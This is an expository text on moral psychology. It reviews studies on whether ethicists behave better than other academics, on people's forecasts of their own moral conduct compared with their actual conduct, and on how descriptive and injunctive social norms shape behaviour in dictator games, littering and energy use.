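Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. On most issues ethicists again reported behaving no better than other academics. The exception was vegetarianism. According to Sneddon (2020), ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian than either comparison group, and their judgements and conduct were markedly consistent only on this topic. They also thought charity more important, but did not give correspondingly more.

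Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, ran a version of the survey in mainland China and added questions based on Confucian virtues, such as whether people break appointments or lie. On most issues they found no significant difference between ethicists and others. Ethicists held stricter views on paying academic membership fees and eating meat, and their reported behaviour matched those views. Only 8% of the professors contacted replied, and ethicists replied at about three times the rate of the others, so the 368 respondents may be unusual. Both replications also relied on self-reported conduct, which the email test gives good reason to distrust.

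Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, regard their findings as a challenge to the view that explicit reasoning can substantially change what people do. This challenge rests on the assumption, which they acknowledge in their survey, that ethicists would have behaved like other professors if they had not taken up ethics. If people who find morality difficult are drawn to study it, reflection could have improved their behaviour and still left it only average. An experiment can avoid this problem by giving moral arguments to only some participants.

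### One class on eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested this question with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. One group read an article on the ethics of eating meat, could watch a related video, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. The other group did the same for charitable giving. According to Scientific American, the researchers chose meat partly because students' views on it are unsettled and the behaviour is easy to measure. They then examined anonymised campus dining card records without the students' knowledge, so students could not skew the results with flattering answers.

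Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019) reported in their early results that 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The share of campus purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards in the meat group, and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The purchase records covered 495 students but not what they ate off campus.

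*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, reports a later experiment with 730 students. All of them read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, and half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. According to a summary by Faunalytics, an organisation that compiles research for animal advocates, students afterwards thought worse of factory farming, pledged to eat more plant-based food and bought less meat in the dining halls. Because every student read Rachels, this design is better suited to testing what the film added. The first experiment, with its charity group, is stronger evidence that the teaching itself changed what students bought. Jalil and colleagues, working separately, also found in 2020 that students bought less meat after studying the ethics of eating it.

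These results show that moral argument can change conduct, but not that argument alone caused the change, since the students also spent most of an hour with classmates and a teaching assistant. Hearing that other students took the issue seriously could have changed their descriptive or injunctive norms as well as their moral ones.

The survey of professors was too small to detect an effect the size of the 7-point fall among the students, so it doesn't show that a career in ethics has less effect than one class. Ethicists were 8 percentage points less likely than professors outside philosophy to have eaten meat the previous evening, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The true difference could be zero, or it could be twice the fall among the students. The two lines of research are therefore compatible on meat, and the German result is in the same direction as those of the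 experiments.

Charity is harder to explain this way, because ethicists asked more of people than their colleagues did and still gave no more. One difference is cost, since a student can take the vegetarian dish for about the same price, while a professor who donates another 2% of her salary has that much less to spend. The class also dealt with a choice that students would face again within hours, before they had time to get used to ignoring the argument. These explanations remain guesses, because nobody has yet run the equivalent test with charity as the recorded behaviour and dining as the control.

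### What makes an endorsed norm bind

Godin and colleagues supposed that people act on moral norms because these are close to the core self. *Moral identity* is the importance of being moral to a person's sense of who they are. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 111 studies, Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour, which is a split of 61 against 39 on the binomial effect size display. Moral identity therefore predicts behaviour weakly, about as well as the professors' ratings of particular acts predicted their conduct.

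Batson's results suggest one reason why the correlation between moral identity and behaviour isn't higher. People can protect a moral self-image by acting fairly or by tossing a coin and ignoring the result, and both groups may score alike on a questionnaire about moral identity. The correlation also doesn't show that strengthening someone's moral identity would change their behaviour.

Honesty oaths offer a more practical test, because researchers can assign them at random. An oath also brings the standard to mind before the act, which proved necessary in Batson's third study. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, a team led by Janis Zickfeld tested 21 oaths that 44 expert researchers had proposed and selected. The 21,506 participants, from Britain and the United States, played an online game in which they could keep more money by evading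 tax. Some took one of the oaths first, and others took none.

Ten of the oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one nearly halved evasion. Evasion without an oath must therefore have been only a little above 17%, so most people were already fairly honest. The best of 21 results is usually partly due to luck, and a repeat would probably find an effect smaller than 8.5 points. Even so, this is a sizeable change for an oath of a few sentences, and the participants' choices affected their pay.

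The other eleven oaths had no statistically reliable effect. If the 22 conditions were roughly equal in size, each had almost 1,000 participants, so an effect as large as the best one would probably have been detected. Promising to be honest is therefore not enough by itself, and something in the content of the promise matters. The researchers found little evidence that an oath's effect depended on the kind of person taking it. Neither the experts nor members of the public correctly predicted which oaths would work best, although the experts came closer.

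IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) mentions two oaths already in use, one for Dutch bankers and one for MBA graduates. The participants in the game swore shortly before a single decision about a specific sum, whereas a banker or graduate swears in general terms and then makes decisions for years, many of them in situations the oath doesn't describe. To find out whether its oath works, a bank would have to test it on its own staff some time after they had sworn it.

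## Predicted and actual conduct when doing right has a cost

Psychologists have asked people to forecast whether they would behave well in a particular situation, then put other people in that situation. Such a forecast is closer to an expectation than to an intention, so it should allow for fear, temptation and pressure from others. In most of these studies the forecasts didn't, and people predicted much better conduct than researchers observed.

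### A request to mislead fellow students

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, tested 149 students at VU University in Amsterdam, one at a time. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then told a made-up story about an experiment in Rome that had kept six people in isolation, unable to see or hear. In the story, all six panicked, some hallucinated, and two begged to stop, but the researchers carried on to avoid spoiling the data. He said he wanted to repeat the experiment on students, whose brains might be more sensitive.

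The experimenter asked the student to write a message persuading the people the student had named to take part. It had to be enthusiastic, use at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and leave out the harmful effects. He hinted that similar paid work might follow. He gave the student three minutes alone to think, then seven minutes alone in a second room, which contained a computer, a mailbox and forms from a university ethics committee. Students who thought the research unethical could report it anonymously by putting a form in the mailbox.

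Refusing carried no penalty, nobody supervised the students while they wrote, and they knew the people at risk. Yet 114 of the 149 wrote the message and did not report the experimenter. Of the rest, 21 refused to write it and 14 reported the experimenter. Nine of those 14 had written the message first, so 83% of the students tried to recruit people they knew.

The researchers described the same situation to 138 other students at the university and asked them what they would do and what the average student there would do.

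| | Forecast for themselves | Forecast for the average student | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

Counting answers in this way can exaggerate people's confidence in themselves. If every student had a 40% chance of obeying and knew it, all of them could correctly answer that they would probably not obey, and the table would show a forecast of 0%. The same problem affects the 18.8%, which is the share of respondents who thought the average student would obey, not their estimate of how many students would. But most students in the laboratory did obey, so people who understood the situation should mostly have predicted obedience.

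The option of reporting was probably also easier to notice in a written description than in the room. According to Bocchiaro and colleagues, students who refused usually made up their minds in the first room and then took little interest in their surroundings. They may never have considered the forms. This could explain some of the shortfall in reporting, but not why so many students wrote the message.

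The researchers found no significant personality differences between the students who obeyed, those who refused and those who reported. They measured six broad traits, including honesty and conscientiousness, and used a series of choices about sharing to classify students as prosocial or individualistic. The groups also didn't differ significantly in gender or church attendance. The students who reported had somewhat more religious faith, but the researchers treat this as only a trend.

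They also warn that they would have needed more than 250 participants to detect smaller differences. Comparing the 14 students who reported with the 114 who obeyed gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which would be very large for a personality trait. The students also filled in the questionnaires after the task, so some may have described themselves to fit what they had just done. The study therefore gives no reason to think that a personality test would have identified the students who defied the experimenter, but it can't rule out that character made a difference.

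Students who obeyed tended to say that the experimenter had expected or asked for it, while those who defied him spoke of their own responsibility. This fits Schwartz's account of how people avoid an obligation by denying responsibility, although the students who obeyed may have thought of the excuse afterwards.

Stanley Milgram had collected similar forecasts in his work on obedience in the 1960s, and found that people greatly underestimated how far they and others would obey. In his first study, 65% of participants followed an experimenter's orders to give a mild-mannered man what seemed to be lethal electric shocks. Milgram's participants were told to give gradually stronger shocks, whereas the Amsterdam students were asked to do something less violent and could end their involvement by refusing once. Bocchiaro and colleagues had expected more obedience than in Milgram's study because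 the harm in theirs was psychological.

### Daffodils, votes and base rates

Most people think they are more likely than their peers to act generously. They could be underestimating their peers or overestimating themselves. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, compared both kinds of prediction with actual behaviour. Across four studies, people consistently overestimated their own generosity and were considerably more accurate about others. Dunning (2013) gives some of the figures in *The paradox of knowing*.

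| Behaviour | Forecast for themselves | Forecast for others | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. For the election, students predicted whether another person would vote after receiving a few facts about that person, such as their interest in the election. People's forecasts for themselves were too high by 23 to 40 percentage points, and their forecasts for others were too high by 3 to 13.

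Epley and Dunning's last two studies suggest a partial explanation. People readily used base rates (the share of people in a population who do something) to predict what others would do, but were unwilling to consult them when predicting their own behaviour.

One simple way to describe this is as a weighted average:

forecast = (1 − k) × base rate + k × impression of the person

Here k is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the forecaster gives to what they know about the individual. Suppose 40% of people who receive an appeal give blood, and Rosa, judging only by what she knows of each person, would give both herself and her colleague Tom a 95% chance of donating. If she uses a k of 0.2 for Tom, she forecasts a 51% chance that he will donate. If she uses a k of 0.9 for herself, she forecasts 89.5%. She thinks equally well of both, but her forecast for Tom relies mostly on what people usually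 do.

Rosa knows her own intentions and can only guess at Tom's, but this may not justify a larger k for herself, because an outsider's impression may predict her behaviour almost as well as her intentions do. In one voting study, people's forecasts of their own behaviour correlated at 0.51 with what they did, and forecasts by peers who had read five facts about them correlated at 0.48. The first figure is close to the average correlation Sheeran found between intention and behaviour. People's forecasts of their own behaviour are therefore fairly good at identifying who will act, but they poorly predict how many people will.

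Dunning calls the error *misguided exceptionalism*, the belief that the pressures that affect other people don't affect oneself. In an experiment he ran with Emily Balcetis, a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces in front of students, who were either alone or in a group of three. People usually help less in a group, because each person waits to see what the others do. Other students predicted that they themselves would be about 90% likely to help in either situation. They expected being in a group to cut helping by others from 72% to 50%, and it actually cut helping from 50% to 23%. They were nearly right about how much a group affects other people, but overestimated how many would help.

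People can also turn down useful help because they trust their intentions too much. Participants in another study thought that a service offering savings tips and monitoring would hardly affect whether they kept to a monthly budget, because they believed that depended on how strongly they meant to save. When researchers randomly assigned people to the service, about 11% more reached their goals than without it. A separate group, asked how the service would affect other people, had predicted 17% more.

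The bias may also depend on culture. At a summer school on Mallorca, children predicted how many sweets they would give to other children, and a week later the researchers asked them to give some. Children from countries that Dunning classes as individualist, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had predicted. Both groups accurately predicted what their peers would give.

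Base rates can only help people who have some idea of them. Students have seen charity drives and elections before, but few have watched anyone respond to a researcher who wants to endanger their friends. This may be why the Amsterdam students misjudged the average student almost as badly as themselves, whereas Epley and Dunning's participants were fairly accurate about others. For an unfamiliar situation, the useful base rate comes from an experiment. The 77% obedience rate in Amsterdam is a better starting point for predicting one's own behaviour than one's own sense of what one would do.

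### Money against another person's pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, compared real and hypothetical choices between money and another person's welfare. In the real version, 20 participants each received £20 and met a second person, actually the researchers' assistant, who was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken it, and the full £1 cancelled it. Participants then watched a prerecorded video of the person's hand reacting, which they believed was live.

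At the end, participants received their remaining money multiplied by a random number between one and ten. If every multiplier was equally likely, each pound spent on the other person cost the participant £5.50 on average.

Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. On average they said they would keep £1.53, while participants with real money kept £12.52, and all of those participants kept something. The researchers had also asked 88 people whether participants would do more or less harm when the choice was real, and 74% expected less, the opposite of what happened.

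But participants in the two versions also answered different questions. Those with real money made 20 graded decisions, while those who read the description had to say whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it at the other person's expense. The average and spread of the readers' answers are almost exactly what would result if two of the 26 kept all £20 and the other 24 kept nothing. A reader who would have paid £8 and kept £12 had no obvious way to say so. The £11 gap therefore partly reflects the form of the question.

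FeldmanHall and colleagues then tested three more hypothetical versions. In one, 63 people read a fuller description. In another, 18 people made all 20 decisions on a computer. In the most realistic, 15 people also met the other person and felt a sample shock, but the money and the later shocks were still imaginary. The amount people said they would keep rose significantly at each step, and in the most realistic version it didn't differ detectably from the amount people kept when the money was real.

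The researchers conclude from their first comparison that "money on the table" overrides people's reluctance to cause harm. Their later result counts against this, because people kept about as much when no real money was at stake. These groups were small, and the true averages could differ by about £3 in either direction, but that is much less than the £11 gap. The gap seems to have come mostly from leaving the situation vague and asking for one overall answer. This is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on hypothetical questions, because answers to a detailed one came close to the real choices.

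Some participants might have kept the money because they suspected the shocks were fake. But the researchers excluded four people who doubted the set-up, and the 15 who believed it most firmly still kept £11.75 on average. The researchers had also recruited people for the real version by describing it as a study of "economic decisions", which may have made keeping money seem more acceptable. They acknowledge this difference but doubt it could explain so large an effect.

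### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, adapted a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, replacing the people with mice. Each participant at Ghent University saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other one. After 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock.

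Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% left the five mice to be shocked. Of 83 others who only read a description of it, 34% said they would do so. People disagree about which choice is right, and the participants had nothing to gain from either, so self-flattery doesn't obviously explain the difference. The result shows that what people do and what they say they would do can differ even when self-interest isn't involved.

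The researchers also tested whether answers to ten standard hypothetical dilemmas predicted the choice about the mice. Participants rated on a five-point scale how appropriate it was to sacrifice one to save several. Each extra point multiplied the odds of saying they would press the button by 2.14 in the hypothetical version, and the odds of pressing it by 1.35 in the real version. The effect in the real version was not statistically significant. Bostyn and colleagues conclude that research on hypothetical dilemmas has little predictive value for behaviour.

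Their evidence is too weak for that. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real version, which includes 2.14, and the two estimates don't differ significantly (p is about 0.36). The researchers also report a Bayes factor of 5.6, meaning the data were 5.6 times as likely if there was no association as under the alternative they chose. But under that alternative, enormous effects, with odds ratios of 12 or more, were quite plausible, so the Bayes factor could favour no association even if there was a modest one.

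There are also ordinary reasons to expect a weaker relation with the real choice. Students answered the hypothetical question about mice right after the ten dilemmas but made the real choice one or two weeks later. In the dilemmas, they rated how appropriate an act was, usually towards people, and by the principle of compatibility such ratings should be poor predictors of a particular act towards mice. The ratings did predict other things about the real choice. Students who had approved more of sacrificing one to save several pressed the button faster, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable.

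Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, object to replacing human victims with mice and changing the harm to electric shocks. They also note that they had published comparisons of real and hypothetical trolley problems several years earlier. Bostyn and colleagues argue in their original article that the conflict between acting and letting harm happen is the same, and that people treat animals much as they treat human outsiders. Bialek (2019) disputes the broader claim that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real moral decisions.

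Participants' doubts about the shocks are another complication. On average, they said they had been 55% sure that no mouse would receive one. The researchers asked only after revealing that the shocks were fake, so hindsight probably raised the figure. Doubt should also have made the real choice feel more like the hypothetical one, so it doesn't easily explain why the two differed.

### Students who cheated less than they forecast

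People sometimes predict worse conduct than researchers observe. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) gave students 15 tedious sums and promised $5 to anyone who solved at least ten. They told the students that a software fault would reveal the answer if they pressed the space bar. Other students saw the same problems one at a time and said whether they would look. On average, these students predicted cheating on 4.8 of the 15 problems, while those who took the test cheated on 1.0.

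The comparison involved only 39 people, but a pilot study that asked for a single overall forecast found a difference almost as large (d = 0.96, compared with 0.98). Individual forecasts varied much more than actual cheating, so the difference may have come largely from a minority who expected to cheat on most of the problems.

Teper and colleagues explain this by arguing that people making a forecast feel only a weak version of the guilt or fear that would stop them from cheating if they were actually tempted. Sensors on the students' chest, neck and palm recorded their bodily reactions throughout, though the students believed the recording had stopped. Those who could cheat showed stronger reactions than those who only forecast, and students with stronger reactions on two of the three measures cheated less or forecast less cheating.

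Doing sums is more stressful than reading them, so the researchers included a third group who took the test with no chance to cheat. On two measures based on the heart and breathing, this group reacted like the forecasters and less strongly than the students who could cheat, whose stronger reactions therefore seem to have come from temptation. On the third measure, palm sweating, the group that couldn't cheat didn't differ significantly from either of the others, so some of that reaction may have come from the arithmetic.

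Sweating and the breathing-related heart measure together accounted for a significant part of the gap between forecast and conduct, though the researchers' estimate was very imprecise. This does not show that emotion caused the honesty, since resisting a temptation could itself be stressful. Another possible explanation is that students wired to a machine felt watched even after hearing that it was off, while the forecasters, who also wore the sensors, had no cheating to hide.

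### Can missing emotion explain the other errors?

Brain imaging also supports the idea that real moral choices involve more emotion than hypothetical ones. In *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions* (2012), FeldmanHall and a partly different team found that real choices activated the amygdala and anterior cingulate, areas involved in emotion and social behaviour. Brain activity during hypothetical choices matched a network that people use for imagining. Discover's *this is your brain on ethics really* calls the results "a bit messy" but praises the method.

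Teper and colleagues suggest that people predict their own feelings badly, and that the feelings they end up having can push them towards doing right or away from it. Guilt may keep a student from cheating, for example, and intimidation may lead a student to obey a stern experimenter. This could reconcile their result with the Amsterdam study and with the moral hypocrisy of Batson's students. But the explanation fits any result unless researchers say in advance which feelings a situation will arouse.

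This explanation fits the shock experiments less well. When FeldmanHall and colleagues let people meet the person at risk and feel a sample shock, people said they would keep more money. If the short description had mainly left out sympathy, they should have said they would keep less. Participants in the real version rated the sample's pain at only 3.25 out of 10, so people may have concluded from it that the shocks were milder than they had imagined.

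The students in Ghent felt strongly about the mice, with an average discomfort of 5.3 out of 7. Those with more empathy for animals felt worse, but they were no more or less likely to press the button. A leading theory of moral judgement predicts that stronger emotion makes people less willing to harm one victim to save several, but more students were willing to do it in reality than in the hypothetical version.

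Another possibility is that forecasters overlook how hard it is to act at all. In Amsterdam, students had to stand up to the experimenter to do the right thing, and at Dunning's university they had to find the daffodil stall and pay. In the arithmetic test, students had to press a key to cheat but could stay honest by doing nothing. Someone who ignored that effort and awkwardness would overestimate defiance, charity and cheating. This resembles Campbell's idea that an act has a higher threshold than a statement. This explanation doesn't fit the result with the mice, where more students pressed the button than said they would.

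Researchers could separate effort from guilt by changing the arithmetic test so that each answer appeared automatically unless the student pressed a key to hide it. Students should still cheat less than others forecast if guilt keeps them honest, but they should now cheat more if the effort of pressing a key matters instead.

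## Dividing money: what others do against what others approve

When people forecast their own generosity, they tend to ignore what others usually do, although other people's behaviour may well affect theirs. That influence is hard to isolate in everyday life because what people do (the descriptive norm) mostly matches what others approve of (the injunctive norm). Researchers can separate the two norms in the dictator game, in which the dictator decides how much of a sum of money to give a second player, who must accept the decision. A dictator who wanted only money would give nothing, but Raihani and McAuliffe (2014), in *Dictator Game Giving*, cite a meta-analysis in which dictators gave about 28% on average.

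### Rules that people follow only if others do

Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that people follow many rules only if they expect enough others to follow them and believe that enough others think they should. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, call these beliefs empirical and normative expectations. These are other terms for the descriptive and injunctive norm.

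A *social norm* is a rule that people follow on the condition that they expect others both to follow it and to approve of following it. These others are people whose conduct and opinions matter to the person, such as relatives or village elders. A convention, such as driving on the right, depends only on what others do. People follow a moral norm because they think it right, whatever they expect of others.

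Suppose three dictators all say that the money ought to be shared equally, but the first treats this as a moral norm, the second as a social norm and the third as a convention. Bicchieri's definitions imply the following choices.

| What the dictator believes about other players | Moral norm | Social norm | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share, and think sharing is right | Shares | Shares | Shares |
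| They share, but think keeping the money is fine | Shares | Keeps | Shares |
| They keep the money, but think sharing is right | Shares | Keeps | Keeps |
| They keep the money, and think that is fine | Shares | Keeps | Keeps |

To find out which kind of rule somebody follows, a researcher has to change what that person expects of others and see whether their behaviour changes. Watching them among fair people wouldn't reveal it, even over years, because everyone shares in the first row. Asking whether sharing is right wouldn't reveal it either, because all three would say yes.

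### Conflicting messages

In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) told some dictators that most other dictators had been fair, giving at least 40% of the money, and told some that most had been selfish, giving 20% or less. Two other messages used the same amounts but described how other dictators thought the money *should* be divided. More dictators divided the money fairly after a message about fairness than after one about selfishness, whether the message described what others did or what they thought should be done.

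Some dictators learned either that most players approved of fairness but acted selfishly, or that most acted fairly but approved of selfishness. The share who divided the money fairly did not differ between these two groups. Raihani and McAuliffe take this to mean that the two norms had equal influence. That follows if the effects of the messages are additive, because each group received one message favouring fairness, and equal shares then mean that the two fairness messages raised fair division by the same amount. But dictators who followed a social norm, dividing fairly only if most others both did so and approved of it, would also behave alike in both groups, because each group learned that one of these conditions failed.

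*Do the Right Thing* takes its subtitle, "but only if others do so", from a further analysis of dictators' beliefs after they read the messages. When the messages conflicted, dictators who expected others to share were more likely to share themselves. Once the researchers controlled for this expectation, dictators' beliefs about what others thought right made no significant difference. This result fits the convention column of the table better than the social norm column.

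The analysis of beliefs is weaker evidence than the comparison of messages. The researchers assigned the messages at random, but the dictators formed their own beliefs, and someone who wants to keep the money has a motive to think that everybody else does too. Bicchieri and colleagues warn that people may project their own preferences when they guess what others do. The two kinds of belief are also hard to separate, since people tend to infer what others approve of from what others commonly do, as *Experiments on norm focusing and losses in dictator games* points out.

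Beliefs about approval did correlate with behaviour in an experiment that Bicchieri ran with Alex Chavez, in which the second player could refuse the offer and leave both with nothing. The first player had $10 and could offer an equal split, offer $2 and keep $8, or let a coin decide between those two divisions. Equal splits and coin tosses each made up 44% of choices, and the other 12% were offers of $2. First players were more likely to toss the coin if they expected more of the second players to call it fair. On average they estimated that 79% would, but only 52% did. Some may have persuaded themselves that others approved, because the coin was worth an average of $6.50 to them, compared with $5 for an equal split. Approval may also matter more when people who disapprove can punish the player, which they can't do in a dictator game.

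### A suggestion that worked better than a fact

Bicchieri and Xiao gave every group a message about norms, so they couldn't tell whether news of fairness made dictators more generous or news of selfishness made them less so. Raihani and McAuliffe added control groups in an online game with a $1 stake and about 1,200 dictators. They told some dictators that most players gave at least 20 cents, or at least 50 cents. Others read, "It is suggested that Player 1 give" one of those amounts "or more". The control groups read an irrelevant sentence about the ages of people on the website, which mentioned the number 20 or 50.

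Information about what others gave had no clear effect, while suggesting an amount made people more likely to give at least that much. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Bicchieri and Xiao's analysis of beliefs. But the suggestion didn't mention other players' opinions, so dictators may have been following what they took to be the researchers' wish rather than an injunctive norm.

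The comparison with the control groups is also unreliable. Among people who read a control message about being at least 20 years old, 48.4% gave 50 cents or more, compared with 37.7% of those who read one about being under 50. People have no good reason to give more after reading about being at least 20, so the difference is probably due to chance. Raihani and McAuliffe compared the 50-cent messages with the less generous control group because it also mentioned the number 50, which would have made those messages look more effective than they were.

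### Drawing attention to litter

Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist at Arizona State University, thought researchers had got mixed results on norms because they ignored what people were paying attention to. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) tested this in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* by studying littering, which most people disapprove of but many do. In two of the experiments, hospital visitors returned to their cars in a parking garage and found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper. There were no bins, so they had to take it with them or drop it.

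On the way to the car, each visitor met a researcher's accomplice, who either walked past or dropped a similar handbill on the floor. The researchers expected the dropped handbill to make people notice the state of the garage, which they had either cleaned or covered with litter. In the second experiment, the garage was always littered, but sometimes the litter was in neat piles, which suggested that someone disapproved of littering.

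| State of the garage | Littered after the accomplice walked past | Littered after the accomplice dropped a handbill |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14% | 6% |
| Covered in litter | 32% | 54% |
| Covered in litter (second experiment) | 33% | 45% |
| Litter swept into piles (second experiment) | 29% | 18% |

The dropped handbill went with more littering where scattered litter suggested that everybody littered, and with less where the floor was clean or the litter had been swept into piles. If people had merely copied the accomplice, littering should have increased in every row. None of the four changes was statistically significant by itself, but in each experiment the increase differed significantly from the decrease. The idea for the piles came from a windy day during the first experiment, when the litter blew into a line against a wall, as though someone had swept it there, and almost nobody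 added to it.

Visitors presumably disapproved of littering about equally whichever garage they walked into, yet the share who littered ranged from 6% to 54%. Cialdini and colleagues hadn't asked for their opinions, so the study doesn't directly test whether visitors broke their own moral norms. The researchers also raise another possible explanation, that a person who litters beside swept piles looks so unpleasant that others want to be unlike them.

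The claim that one piece of litter can keep a place cleaner is less secure. In a women's dormitory, 10.7% of residents littered when the floor by the mailboxes was clean, 3.6% when it held only a conspicuous piece of watermelon rind, and 26.7% when it was covered in litter. However, FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching resource, describes a 2021 replication in which people again responded to whether a place was clean or dirty, but a single piece of litter could lead them to litter more.

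Later work by the same group supports the point about attention. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini, 2000) reports three experiments in which 552 adults followed the norm against littering only when their attention had been drawn to it. In *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, drawing people's attention to disapproval of littering reduced littering in both clean and littered places, even away from where they had received the reminder. Drawing attention to what others did had a much narrower effect. Batson's mirror had similarly made students fairer only when they already had a standard in mind.

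### Approval and intention, conduct and behaviour

Surveys cover many more behaviours than these experiments. Manning (2009), in *The Effects of Subjective Norms on Behaviour*, combined 196 studies that used the theory of planned behaviour. Descriptive norms were more strongly related to behaviour than injunctive norms, and part of the relation between descriptive norms and behaviour did not pass through intention. That relation was also stronger for behaviours that society doesn't approve of. People are most likely to condemn these behaviours in principle, so this is where what others do competes most with a stated moral norm.

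Melnyk, van Herpen and colleagues (2019), in *The Mechanisms of Social Norms' Influence on Consumer Decision Making*, combined 297 studies covering about 110,000 respondents. They found that descriptive norms (what others do) had the stronger effect on behaviour, but injunctive norms (what others approve of) were more strongly related to intentions. They suggest that people copy others without much thought, whereas an injunctive norm makes them think about their obligations and what else they want.

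This could account for part of the intention–behaviour gap. Suppose a student tells her parents that she intends to drink less. She is probably thinking of what they approve of when she says it. On Friday night she is among friends who are drinking, and their behaviour is easier to see than her parents' opinion. She may have been sincere with her parents, and her intention may not have changed by Friday.

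But most of this evidence is correlational. A heavy drinker tends to choose friends who drink, and may overestimate how much everyone else drinks, so her drinking could cause the descriptive norm she reports. Albarracín and colleagues' ranking of interventions, which put descriptive norms ahead of injunctive ones, is somewhat better evidence of causation. Melnyk and colleagues also left out illegal acts and norms about how to treat other people, which excludes much of what people would call morality.

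### Norm messages outside the laboratory

Field trials show that telling people what others do can improve behaviour or make it worse. In a trial that Raihani and McAuliffe describe, researchers told 287 American households how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. Households that had used more than average cut back, but those that had used less began to use more. Adding a smiling or sad face to the comparison, to show approval or disapproval, prevented this increase.

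The Petrified Forest in Arizona already had signs forbidding visitors to take the fossilised wood. When researchers added signs saying that "many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park", more people stole it. The new signs were meant to discourage theft, but they also implied that it was normal.

Results from other trials conflict on which norm works better. Adolescents ate more fruit after learning how much their peers ate, but learning how much their peers thought they *ought* to eat didn't change what they ate and lowered their intentions to eat fruit. In a study of retirement saving, employees said they would save more when an expert advised it than when they heard that most employees were saving. But the employees only stated an intention, and expert advice is not the same as peer approval.

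Published averages probably overstate what norm messages achieve, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that don't. Meta-analysts who correct for this usually get smaller estimates. A public body planning a campaign would therefore do better to test its message first on some of the households it serves than to expect the published effect.

One problem with the dictator game is that its stakes are small. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (Jiménez-Buedo, 2026) reports a meta-analysis in which dictators gave away less as the stakes rose. Espín and Jorrat (2025) ran an online game with 1,195 people and found no significant difference in selfishness between real and hypothetical choices over £1. Giving away part of a pound may therefore be little harder than saying one would.

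Jiménez-Buedo also describes experiments in which dictators gave less when they could hide their choice, and often took money from the other player when the rules allowed it. Some researchers conclude that dictators share mainly to avoid looking mean or to please the experimenter. Others reply that dictators follow a norm in every version, since their choices match what people say is appropriate in that game. Either way, Jiménez-Buedo argues, the results describe behaviour in the game and give little basis for predicting how generous someone will be elsewhere. This limit applies more to the amounts people give than to the finding that expectations affect behaviour, which the littering and energy studies support with evidence of real conduct.

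### When local practice contradicts a stated principle

Suppose Vera, a restaurant inspector, says that inspectors should never accept gifts, and then moves to an office where most of them do. The evidence suggests that she is more likely to accept one there, but not how much more likely. None of the dictator, littering and energy studies measured people's own moral norms and then placed them among others who broke those norms. An experiment could do this by asking people about fairness some weeks before a dictator game and then randomly varying what they learn about other players.

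Until then, the best evidence about Vera is how she behaved the last time her colleagues broke a rule she had been keeping. A clean record from an honest office is less informative, because it corresponds to the first row of the table. Asking her whether her colleagues will influence her won't help much, since Dunning found that people expect group pressure to affect everyone but themselves. Her sense of obligation is some evidence, but she could easily use "everyone here does it" to deny responsibility, in Schwartz's sense.

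Vera may also be wrong about her colleagues. Bicchieri and colleagues describe *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most people privately dislike a practice but go along with it because they think the others approve. Asking inspectors directly might not reveal this, since they could give whatever answer seemed safest. A researcher could instead ask each inspector to toss a coin in secret before answering whether accepting gifts is all right. Those who got heads would answer truthfully, and those who got tails would say "yes". Of 200 inspectors, about 100 would answer truthfully, so if 60 said "no", the researcher would estimate that about 60% of inspectors disapprove of the gifts. The estimate would be too high if some inspectors who got tails were unwilling to say "yes".

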